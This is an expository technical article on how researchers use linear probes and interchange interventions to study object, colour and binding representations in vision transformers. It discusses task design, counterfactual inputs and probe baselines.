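# Linear probing and causal intervention on object representations in vision transformers

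## Vision transformers, object representations and the two kinds of test

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that move information between the vectors. These networks classify photographs, outline objects, estimate depth and supply visual input to models that answer questions about images. Nobody programs a concept of an object into them, so researchers ask whether training produces one. They test whether the vectors encode which objects an image contains and the objects' properties and relations, and whether the network's output depends on that information.

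Researchers study object representations in vision transformers with two kinds of test, probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the network's internal vectors to predict some fact about the image, such as the colour of an object. If it succeeds, the fact is recoverable from the vectors, but the network may not use it. In an intervention, the researcher changes the vectors during a run and observes the effect on the output. Interventions are meant to settle whether the network uses the fact, but it is harder than it looks to tell how far they do.

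### One image, step by step

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the vision transformer, which applies the transformer, a network designed for text, to images with as few changes as possible. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side divides into 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in total. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels and holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The network multiplies these values by a learned matrix to produce a vector called the patch token, which has 768 numbers in the Base model and 1,024 in the Large model. It then updates every patch's token at each layer, of which Base has 12 and Large has 24.

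The multiplication ignores a patch's position, so two identical patches of sky would become identical tokens. To distinguish them, the network adds to each token a learned vector that depends only on position. At the start of training, these vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn which patches are neighbours. The network also adds a summary token, written [CLS], to the 196 patch tokens. This token starts as the same learned vector for every image and collects information from the patches through the layers. In the original design, it is the only token that the final classifier receives.

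Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, the network computes for every token a "query" and a "key", two vectors derived from the token by learned matrices. The dot product of one token's query with another's key (multiply the two vectors entry by entry, then add up) sets how much information flows from the second token to the first. Several attention heads, 12 in Base, do this in parallel with matrices of their own. The other part, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. Neither part overwrites the token. Leaving out a normalisation step, the update of the tokens $z$ is

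$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attention}(z), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(z').$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream. They were writing about language models, but vision transformers have the same additive structure. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, and layers can keep information separate by storing it in different parts of the vector space. This makes it easy to pause the run after any layer and either copy the tokens for a probe or alter them and let the remaining layers continue.

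### How the models learn

What a vision transformer learns depends on its training as well as its architecture, and the models in this literature differ mainly in their training. Supervised ImageNet training uses about 1.3 million labelled photographs to teach the network to sort images into 1,000 categories. CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), learns to match images with their captions, using 400 million pairs from the internet. Masked autoencoding (MAE), introduced in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021), hides a random 75% of an image's patches, leaving 49 of 196 visible, and trains the network to reconstruct the missing pixels.

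DINO trains without labels or captions. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) cut several crops from each image and trained a "student" network, which receives both large and small crops, to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network, which receives only large ones. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's past weights. In the last layer, the summary token's attention traced the outlines of objects, although the training had not marked any outlines. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) adds a second task, in which the student must match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student, and uses 142 million selected images. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled the method to 6.7 billion parameters and 1,689 million web images. Long training had been degrading the similarities between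 patch tokens, so DINOv3 also added a penalty that keeps these similarities close to those from an earlier stage of training.

When two of these models differ in what they encode about objects, the training task is the obvious explanation, but their differences in size and training images could also be responsible.

### Tokens that store something else

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that the token at a patch does not always describe that patch. In a large DINOv2 model, about 2% of the patch tokens were vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest, and they lay mostly on plain background that resembled its surroundings. A linear probe recovered the position of such a token in the image 22.8% of the time, against 41.7% for ordinary tokens. Yet a classifier given just one of these outliers identified the type of aircraft in a photograph with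 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for one ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. They added a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no patch and can hold this information instead, and the outliers disappeared.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, reproduced the main result but corrected which models it applies to. They found that some small models also have the outliers, while DINO and certain sizes of DINOv2 do not. Registers have since become routine. DINOv3 has four, and *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer design, includes four by default.

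Vision transformers can hold information about an object in tokens outside the object's own patches. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found features in DINOv2 that activate only when an image contains a particular object, such as a rabbit, and then everywhere except on that object. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) found that object tokens in a CLIP model attend almost entirely to background tokens after the sixth of twelve layers, and suggests that the processing may have moved there. A probe limited to the object's patches can therefore miss such information, and an edit limited to them can come after the information has already moved elsewhere.

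### Four things a model might encode about objects

Take an image of a red square beside a blue circle. A model might encode:

1. a property of an object: this thing is red;
2. which patches form one object: these four patches belong together, and that fifth one does not;
3. which features go together: red with square, blue with circle;
4. a relation between objects: the two differ in colour.

Representing an object's properties is different from grouping its patches together or comparing it with another object. *I Walk the Line* (2026) used images of two blobs identical in shape, colour and texture, so that only the grouping of patches could distinguish them. Lepori and colleagues studied relations, using models trained to judge whether two coloured shapes are the same or different. This judgment requires a model to represent the properties and then compare them, and a model can do the first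 without the second.

Grouping patches and pairing features are both called binding, and there are good reasons to think binding is difficult. If a network represents only which features are present anywhere in the image, a red square with a blue circle gives "red, blue, square, circle", and so does a blue square with a red circle. Image generators make this type of error. Given a prompt for a dog in sunglasses and a cat in a sun-hat, they may put both items on both animals. Binding can also fail separately in people, as in patients with Balint's syndrome, who still perceive features but lose the ability to combine them.

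Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, collected cognitive scientists' objections to vision transformers in particular. One objection is that the networks have no dedicated mechanism to group parts of each image flexibly. Another is that they run once from first layer to last, without recurrent loops that could refine a provisional grouping. A third is that they manipulate patterns of numbers, with no explicit symbols for "object one" and "object two". Some engineers responded by building grouping into the network. Slot Attention, for example, adds a small set of slots that compete for patches.

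Li and colleagues reply that training may still produce a mechanism that isn't built into the architecture, if knowing which patches belong together helps with the training task. Attention could support such a mechanism because it already compares tokens in pairs. Probes can test whether one arises. Since a token covers only one patch, any grouping across a larger object must appear as a relation between tokens. Li and colleagues therefore look for a same-object signal, which is information in two patch tokens about whether they belong to one object. This signal is evidence about the grouping of patches (item 2), but it does not guarantee the pairing of features (item 3). A network could group its patches perfectly and still lose the information about which colour went with which shape by the time it fills the summary token.

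### Probes, interventions and directions

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear probe as a general tool for inspecting networks. The probe predicts a property from a weighted sum of a vector's entries, and training it does not change the network under study. Alain and Bengio compared it to a thermometer. In ResNet-50, an older type of image classifier, the error of such probes fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. A layer cannot add information about the image that its input lacked, but it can change the information into a form that makes linear prediction easier. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a picture of a lion next to the raw code of the image file. The code contains the same information as the picture, but a person could not read it quickly enough to escape the lion.

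Interventions on internal vectors originated separately in causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's influence on an output passes through a chosen intermediate step. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces the most common version today to work on language models by Vig and colleagues in 2020 and Meng and colleagues in 2022. In this version, called an interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on two images, the base and the source, and replaces a state in the base run with its value from the source run. If the output changes to what the source value would imply, that is evidence that the state matters. An ablation removes or scrambles part of a representation without substituting a meaningful value.

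Experiments on the outlier tokens have used both editing and ablation. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced these tokens in a CLIP-type model to about ten neurons, which are single units inside the MLPs. When they copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and zeroed it elsewhere, the outlier moved to that patch. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect. Zeroing the chosen neurons everywhere cut the model's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, whereas moving the outliers to an empty extra token left accuracy unchanged. Evidently the model needs an outlier token but its location doesn't matter, a conclusion that the ablation alone would not have supported.

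Most experiments on objects edit a direction, which is finer than a whole neuron or token. If a token had only two numbers, it would be a point on a sheet of paper, and a network might place four objects as follows.

| Object | First number | Second number | Colour score (0.6 × first + 0.8 × second) | Shape score (−0.8 × first + 0.6 × second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 5 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
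| Red square | −1.4 | 4.8 | 3 | 4 |
| Blue circle | 1.4 | −4.8 | −3 | −4 |
| Blue square | −5 | 0 | −3 | 4 |

A weighted sum of the two numbers gives the colour, though neither number does alone. The weights 0.6 and 0.8 define a direction, which can be drawn as an arrow from the centre of the sheet towards the upper right. A point's colour score is its distance along that arrow, and its shape score is its distance along a second arrow at right angles to the first. Moving the red circle's point six units backwards along the colour arrow, from (5, 0) to (1.4, −4.8), makes the circle blue and changes both raw numbers without changing the shape score.

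A subspace is everything reachable by moving along one or more chosen directions. On the sheet, the subspace for colour is a single line through the centre. In a real token of 768 numbers, colour may take several directions, which researchers read or edit together. We have little reason to expect the individual numbers in the stream to be meaningful because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space along with every matrix that acts on it would not change the model's behaviour. The idea that properties correspond to directions at all is a working hypothesis, though a productive one.

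### Four claims of rising strength

With these tools a researcher can defend four claims about a piece of information, each asking more of the evidence than the one before:

1. The information is decodable: some probe can recover it.
2. It is decodable in a simple form, which the researcher has to name, such as a weighted sum.
3. Changing it changes the output.
4. The model uses it in the stated role when it processes ordinary images.

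The order is based on evidence and not strictly on logic, since a model might well use information in a form that no simple probe can read. But researchers do work in this order in practice, and they can easily establish one claim and report the next.

Suppose a vision transformer sorts photographs of tomatoes into ripe and unripe. A researcher believes that, halfway through the network, the tokens covering the fruit encode its colour along one direction, and that the network uses this encoding to judge ripeness.

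Suppose first that two numbers in the token matter, and that red fruit produces (1, 1) in warm light and (−1, −1) in cold, while green fruit produces (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The colour can be decoded perfectly by multiplying the two numbers, since the product is positive only for red fruit. But no weighted sum sorts all four cases correctly, so the claim about a single direction is false. A linear probe would therefore fail, while a quadratic probe would succeed because it can use products.

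Now suppose colour lies along one direction, so that a linear probe reads it almost without error. The growers photographed ripe tomatoes after removing the stems, and the network learned to classify ripeness by whether a stem is present. When the researcher moves the tokens from red to green along the colour direction, the network still classifies the tomato as ripe, because its later layers don't use the colour information.

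Finally, suppose that the same edit does change the output from "ripe" to "unripe". The edited tokens now combine a green colour with the texture and gloss of a red fruit, a combination that no photograph in the collection produces. A later component that detects mould responds to this combination and pushes the output towards "unripe". On ordinary photographs, that component is inactive and the output depends on the stem. The output has therefore changed as the researcher predicted, even though the network does not judge ripeness by colour. An edit from green to red would have revealed the problem, because the mould detector would again have pushed the output towards "unripe", whereas the hypothesis predicts "ripe".

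## Stating a testable hypothesis and designing the images

To be testable, a hypothesis about whether a network uses the colours of objects must specify how the output should change when a researcher edits a colour. Researchers therefore write the hypothesis as a causal model, a small algorithm that solves the network's task in named steps. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as having input, intermediate and output variables. Each variable has a set of possible values, and a rule computes each non-input variable from earlier ones. Researchers then use probes and interventions to look for the intermediate variables inside the network.

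*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates the procedure with a network that adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes P = X + Y and then P + Z. For the base input 4, 2, 8, P is 6 and the output is 14. For the source input 3, 8, 7, P is 11 and the output is 18. Setting P to 11 in the base run should give 11 + 8 = 19, which is not the correct sum for either input. Researchers call this predicted output the counterfactual label and can compute it without running the network. They then copy the state they believe holds P from the source run into the base run and check whether the network outputs 19.

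### Two tasks written as algorithms

Lepori and colleagues applied this approach to judgments of sameness. In their discrimination task, an image contains two coloured shapes, and the network should answer "same" if they match in both shape and colour. Lepori and colleagues hypothesised that the network proceeds as follows:

1. Read the shape and colour of each object.
2. Compare the two shapes, and compare the two colours.
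3. Answer "same" if both comparisons find a match, and "different" otherwise.

Given a red star and a blue star, the algorithm answers "different". Under this hypothesis, changing the blue star's colour variable to red should change the answer to "same", but changing its shape variable instead should leave the answer as "different".

The relational match-to-sample task (RMTS) comes from research on animals and children. Many species can learn discrimination, but animals and children under six struggle with RMTS. An image contains four objects in two pairs, a "display" pair in the top left corner and a "sample" pair elsewhere, and the network should say whether the two pairs show the same relation. The algorithm becomes:

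1. Read the shape and colour of all four objects.
2. Judge whether the display pair matches, and whether the sample pair matches.
3. Answer "same" if the two judgments agree, and "different" otherwise.

| Display pair | Sample pair | Judgments | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two red stars | Two blue circles | Same, same | Same |
| Two red stars | Blue circle, green circle | Same, different | Different |
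| Red star, yellow star | Two blue circles | Different, same | Different |
| Red star, yellow star | Blue circle, green circle | Different, different | Same |

The answer depends only on whether the members of each pair match, so a network that solves the task has to work this out for both pairs. Comparing objects across the pairs doesn't help, since the stars never resemble the circles. Knowing whether one pair matches isn't enough either, because matching and non-matching pairs each appear with both answers.

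The network need not store the two judgments as separate variables. Geiger and colleagues studied a version of RMTS with symbols instead of images, and pointed out that other algorithms also solve it perfectly. One of them keeps the identity of the first object and leaves all the comparisons to the final step. Because these algorithms produce the same behaviour, Geiger and colleagues used interchange interventions to distinguish them in a small network they trained on the task. The best interventions on the two judgments produced the predicted output up to 100% of the time. Interventions on the first object's identity did so at most 55% of the time, where chance is 50%.

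Even when a researcher successfully swaps a judgment, the copied state may hold representations of the two objects, which the network compares later, rather than the judgment itself. Geiger and colleagues found an example in a language model that judged whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". The apparent representation of this relation decomposed almost perfectly into representations of the two words. The equality judgments in their small network did not decompose this way.

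*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) points out that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that give the predicted output, compares the network only with the hypothesis's final answer, not with the steps that led to it. If two algorithms predict the same answer for every swap in an experiment, the experiment can't tell them apart, however high the score. The images therefore have to allow swaps for which the rival algorithms predict different answers.

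### Images that block easier solutions

Lepori and colleagues drew 16 shapes in 16 colours, which gives 256 objects. These form 256 matching pairs and 32,640 non-matching ones, so if pairs were drawn at random, a network that always answered "different" would score above 99%. To prevent this, they made half of the images "same" and half "different". The training, validation and test sets each have 6,400 images, which are 224 pixels square with a white background.

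The objects line up with the patch grid. In models with 32-pixel patches, each object fits inside one patch, and in models with 14- or 16-pixel patches, it occupies exactly four. Each object's position varies by a few pixels within its patch or patches. The researcher therefore knows which tokens initially contain information about each object, as with words in a sentence.

Colours also vary. Each pixel of a red object has red, green and blue values drawn anew for each image from normal distributions centred on 233, 30 and 90. Two red stars therefore never have identical pixels, so the network can't solve the task by comparing one pixel from each object.

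A network could still memorise the 256 objects. To test for this, Lepori and colleagues trained separate copies of the models on only 32 of the 256 shape-colour combinations, two colours for each shape. They tested these copies on combinations missing from the training images, although every shape and colour had appeared in training. They also used entirely new shapes and colours. On the new shapes and colours, a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, trained on all 256 combinations, scored 95.8% in discrimination and 90.5% in RMTS.

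The hardest test set has 1,024 photorealistic images, which Lepori and colleagues rendered in the 3D program Blender. Each image shows two objects from a set of 16 on a table in a sunlit room. The objects' rotation and distance vary, the camera views them from one of four angles, and one object may partly hide the other. The models received no further training for these images.

| Pretraining | Images in pretraining | Discrimination | Discrimination, unseen combinations | RMTS | RMTS, unseen combinations | Photorealistic discrimination |
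|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 99.3% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 99.5% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 94.7% | 48.0% |
| Supervised ImageNet | 14.2 million | 97.5% | 95.7% | 89.3% | 84.0% | 53.0% |
| DINO | 1.28 million | 95.6% | 94.7% | 87.7% | 85.2% | 50.9% |
| MAE | 1.28 million | 98.0% | 94.9% | 93.4% | 85.3% | 52.4% |
| None | – | 80.5% | 76.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% | 49.9% |

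All of these models are Base size, and the columns for unseen combinations come from the copies trained on 32 combinations. Chance is 50% throughout.

Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the task, continuing to train its weights for 200 passes through the images. The results therefore describe networks that have learned to judge sameness. They don't show that CLIP compares objects when it matches photographs with captions. But pretraining does help, because the network without it failed RMTS even on its own training images.

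The two models with the most pretraining data did best on RMTS, and Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of data matters more than the training task. The results in the table only partly support this, because MAE beat the supervised model on RMTS after pretraining on less than a tenth as many images.

DINOv2 scores 99.5% on discrimination with the coloured shapes but 48.0% with the photorealistic images, so a high score on simple images reveals little about how the model solves the task. The two scores also limit which experiments make sense. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models, recommends that a model should generally perform a task well, on both the original and the counterfactual inputs, before anyone analyses how it does so. DINOv2 meets this condition on the coloured shapes but not on the photorealistic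 images, where a change from "different" to "same" after an edit would be hard to interpret because the model answers at chance.

Another way to deal with a shortcut is to include an answer option that a model using the shortcut would choose. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) does this in a version of RMTS for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. The model sees two sample images that share a pattern, such as small-large-small, under a made-up name, and chooses which of two further images should have the same name. One option keeps the pattern with new objects, while the other reuses the samples' objects and breaks the pattern. The choice shows whether the model is matching patterns or objects. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 chose the option that kept the pattern every time, and GPT-5.4-mini chose it 32% of the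 time.

Minegishi and colleagues also found that the models chose the pattern less often when pixel noise varied the colours and sizes slightly, without turning any red object blue or any small one large. At the strongest noise, the rate fell from about 100% to 92% in a large Gemma 4 model and from about 75% to 50% in a small one. Noise that blocks a pixel-matching shortcut can also make the intended solution harder, so a researcher should check accuracy again after adding it.

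### Choosing the base and the source

An interchange intervention takes the new value from a second image, the counterfactual input. The choice of this image affects the result as much as the choice of task, and Mueller and colleagues observe that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. In one of their language tasks, a model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. If the counterfactual sentence replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random name, not whether it can choose between the original two.

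In a discrimination task, an edit might copy the network's answer instead of a property of an object. Suppose the base image has an orange star on the left and a brown star on the right, so the correct answer is "different". A researcher wants to make the left star brown and see the answer change to "same". If the source image contained two brown triangles, its answer would be "same". An edit that copied only this answer would change the base image's answer as predicted, even though it transferred no colour.

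Lepori and colleagues avoided this by choosing a source with the same label as the base. Suppose the source, also labeled "different", has a brown triangle and a green triangle, and the researcher copies from the brown triangle into the orange star.

| What the edit transfers | What the network then compares | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | Brown star, brown star | Same |
| The whole object | Brown triangle, brown star | Different |
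| The source's verdict | (no new comparison) | Different |
| Nothing | Orange star, brown star | Different |

Only a transfer of colour alone gives "same".

For edits in the opposite direction, both images are labelled "same". The base might have two blue circles and the source two red triangles. Making one circle red should change the answer to "different", and copying the source's verdict would again fail. This direction is a weaker test because changing the circle to any other colour except blue, or changing its shape, would also make the two objects differ. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge this problem with a control that copied from the wrong object, which could turn "same" into "different" but not the reverse.

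In about half of their RMTS pairs of base and source images, an edit could succeed by copying the source's answer, without transferring the intended colour or shape. To make each source image, they chose one pair of objects to edit in the base, took an object from the other pair and gave it the colour or shape that they wanted to transfer. For example, a base with two red stars, a blue circle and a green circle has the answer "different", because only the stars match. Making the blue circle green should change the answer to "same". The source is the same image with one red star recoloured green. Neither of its pairs matches, so the two judgments agree and the source's answer is also "same".

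The next base image has a red star, a yellow star, a blue circle and a green circle, and its answer is "same". The source image is identical except that the red star is green. The two stars still differ from each other, so the source's answer is also "same". Making the blue circle green in the base should change the answer to "different", so copying the source's answer would give the wrong result.

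The shortcut works only when the recoloured object comes from a matching pair. This is true of all the images in which both pairs match (a quarter of the total) and half of those in which only one pair matches (half of the total). Copying the verdict would therefore score about 50% in RMTS, compared with 0% in discrimination. Lepori and colleagues suggest that this may be why their RMTS swaps still "succeed" about half the time in the deeper layers. A score near 100% rules out the shortcut as the whole explanation, but a score of 60% is hard to interpret unless the researcher reports separate scores for images where the shortcut works and images where it fails.

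Some tasks don't need careful pairing. Muratore and Mathis paired language-model prompts at random within comparable groups and took the expected answers from the model's own outputs. With equal data and training, their method performed about as well as one that used curated pairs. For judgments of sameness, though, random pairing would give the source and base opposite labels about half the time, which would bring back the shortcut that Lepori and colleagues removed from the discrimination task.

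### Choosing tokens and layers

The researcher must also decide where in the network to look. With 196 patch tokens and 12 layers, a Base model has 2,352 places to read or edit a token. Aligning the objects with the patches narrows the tokens to four per object. To narrow the layers, Lepori and colleagues measured where the object tokens attend.

For each attention head, they calculated the share of attention that an object's tokens give to patches outside that object. They took the larger of the two objects' shares, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and averaged over 1,000 images:

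$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{\text{images}} \max(a_1, a_2).$$

If one object sends 20% of its attention outside itself and the other sends 30%, the score for that image is 0.3. Scores near 0 indicate a local head, which moves information within objects, and scores near 1 indicate a global head.

In the CLIP model, local heads dominate the first half of the network and global heads the second. Attention within objects peaks at layer 3 (layers are numbered 0 to 11). Attention between the two members of a pair peaks at layer 6 in discrimination and layer 5 in RMTS, and in RMTS attention between the pairs peaks afterward. After layer 6, attention shifts to the background. Lepori and colleagues call the early part of the network the perceptual stage and the later part the relational stage. The peaks fall at the same layers on the photorealistic images.

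On one example image, an attention head in layer 1 linked the patches of each object from left to right. A head in layer 5 linked every patch of an object to all its other patches, and a head in layer 6 linked the two objects. Lepori and colleagues picked these heads at random, so they are examples rather than a full account of the mechanism.

The peaks occur in the same order as the steps in the hypothesis, which suggests where each variable should be. Shape and colour should be available in the object's own tokens before the comparison begins, and the judgment on a pair should appear around the layer where attention between the two objects peaks. The intervention results support this. Swapping shape or colour works in the early layers and fails from layer 5 onwards, while editing a pair's judgment works reliably at layer 5.

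The right layers for intervention differ between models. DINOv2 also has two stages, but in RMTS its attention within pairs peaks at layer 8 and between pairs at the last layer. In the supervised model, the two stages are less distinct. DINO and MAE mix local and global heads throughout, and the network that learned discrimination from scratch has almost no local heads. For these models, attention does not clearly indicate where to intervene, so a researcher has to try every layer.

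The pattern also doesn't show that a model solves the task in two steps. MAE reaches 98.0% in discrimination without the pattern, while DINOv2 performs at chance on the photorealistic images despite having it. Attention weights don't show what information passes between tokens. In a test image with two identical cars and a boat, Li and colleagues found correlations of only 0.16 and 0.20 between attention in DINOv2's middle layers and the same-object signal.

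Lepori and colleagues obtained stronger evidence that the stages are useful by building them into the training of new networks. One penalty pushed some heads to attend first within objects, then between the members of a pair and, for RMTS, then between pairs. Another pushed the network to keep shape and colour in different halves of each token at layer 3. In networks that learned discrimination from scratch with 32 combinations, either penalty raised test accuracy from 76.5% to about 94%. In RMTS, accuracy stayed at or below 55% with either penalty alone but exceeded 90% with both. Two-stage processing therefore makes these tasks easier to learn, but these results don't show that the pretrained models depend on it.

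### What photographs add

In photographs, the researcher no longer controls which properties occur together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, notes that object size, object class and the distance between patches are correlated. Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well at predicting whether two patches belong to the same object by detecting closeness. Patches of the same object tend to be farther apart when the object is large, so an effect of distance can look like an effect of size. Singal separates these factors by comparing only pairs that are similar in distance or size.

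The answers are also unbalanced. In the photographs that Li and colleagues used, 72.6% of patch pairs belong to different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% on the balanced sets of coloured shapes. Counterfactual pairs are also harder to obtain, because two photographs of a street rarely differ only in the colour of one car. For their closest comparisons, Li and colleagues had to construct an image with two identical red cars, a similar car of another make and a red boat.

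Finally, the edges of real objects don't follow the patch grid. Li and colleagues cut each photograph into 1,369 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A square object 70 pixels wide that doesn't line up with this grid touches 36 patches and fills only 16 of them. Singal labels each patch by majority vote, so a patch that is 55% dog and 45% sofa is labeled dog. The token for that patch may represent both objects. If it does, a probe that links the token to the sofa is marked wrong even though the token represents the sofa, and an intervention meant for the dog may also alter the sofa.

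## Training a probe and checking its score

Once each object or patch has a label, a researcher can train a probe to predict the label from the network's tokens. For example, a researcher might want to know whether layer 6 of a Base model encodes the colour of each object in the images of two coloured shapes.

The researcher runs the network on every image and saves the tokens after each layer. An object covers four patches, so the probe's input for one object might be its four tokens joined end to end (4 × 768 = 3,072 numbers) or their average (768 numbers). To tell red from other colours, the probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability:

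$$p(\text{red}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

$h$ is the input, $w$ holds one weight per number and $b$ is a constant. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%. This is logistic regression. For 16 colours, the probe has 16 sets of weights and predicts the colour with the highest sum. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives the correct answer, usually with a penalty on large weights. The researcher tunes the penalty on validation images and reports accuracy on test images.

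Researchers split the data by image because two patches from one photograph share its lighting and, after a few layers of attention, much of their content. If one patch is in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the photograph. Researchers also hold out combinations of properties, so that a probe trained on red circles and blue stars has to recognise red in a red star. The averages used to rescale the tokens should also come only from the training images, as they did in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), which decoded the appearance of patches from their tokens.

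The researcher then trains a new probe at every layer. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) did this to predict the distance from the camera to each part of an indoor scene, and its linear probes had their lowest average error, 0.875 metres, at layer 8 of 12. The best of 12 scores is partly luck, so the researcher should choose the layer using the validation images and measure its score on the test images.

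### What to compare the score with

Suppose the colour probe is right 95% of the time. That accuracy should be compared with at least the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, regardless of the tokens. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) also used blank images for comparison. Its probes recognised objects in greyscale pictures, but on blank images they did about as well as always giving the most common answer, so their success depended on the pictures.

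Another useful comparison is with a probe trained on the raw pixels or the patch embeddings, which are the tokens before the first layer. Only an improvement over that probe's score is evidence that the layers did something useful for the probe. Each number in a patch embedding is a weighted sum of pixel values, and so is the average redness of a patch. A linear probe can therefore often read colour before any layer has run. The comparison matters even more for position, because the network itself supplies the position of each patch. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* trained linear probes on the object tokens of only 90 images to predict where each object stood in a row of three, and the probes were almost perfect on 30 test images. The same probes recovered the order from background tokens near the objects. In a model trained on astronomical data,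 *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) found that several properties of galaxies were linearly decodable before the first layer, while others became easier to decode with depth.

Repeating the probe on an untrained network, with the same architecture but random weights, shows how much of the score comes from training. In *From Edges to Depth*, the error was about 1.07 metres with an untrained network, not much worse than the 0.875 metres with the trained one. Position alone gives a fair guess at depth, because the floor at the bottom of an indoor photograph is usually closer than whatever is at the top.

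Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested this comparison on drawings of four people and two animals. They predicted the positions of all six from DINOv3's summary token and scored the probe by R², the share of the variation that it predicts. DINOv3 scored 0.88 and an untrained copy scored 0.33. Both probes used the same penalty on large weights, which put the untrained network at a disadvantage because its tokens vary less. A baseline needs as much tuning as the model it is compared with, and when Kutluozen and colleagues tuned the penalty, the untrained network's score rose to 0.66.

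Random weights do this well because a wide network computes many different functions of the image, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth property. In a simulation with two hidden variables, a linear probe could predict them almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore suggest also predicting in the opposite direction, from the properties to the token. The positions accounted for 18% of the variance in DINOv3's summary token, compared with 2% in the untrained network's. The researchers also trained probes on the average of the patch tokens, using drawings in one style, and tested them on drawings in another. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained network. DINOv3 has learned something about position that still holds when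 the drawing style changes, but most of the variation in its summary token comes from other things. Kutluozen and colleagues expect edits along directions found by such probes to work on familiar images and be less reliable on unfamiliar ones, though they have not tested this.

The researcher can shuffle the training labels and train the probe again. Its test accuracy should fall to chance. If it doesn't, information about the test labels has probably leaked into the training data.

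### Control tasks and the strength of the probe

A probe can succeed by memorising particular items that recur in the test set, and shuffling labels at random does not reveal this. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a control task to test for memorisation. They probed ELMo, a language model, for the part of speech of each word in a sentence. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "cat" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

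| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the usual way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably improve selectivity. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may have been higher on the first layer because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

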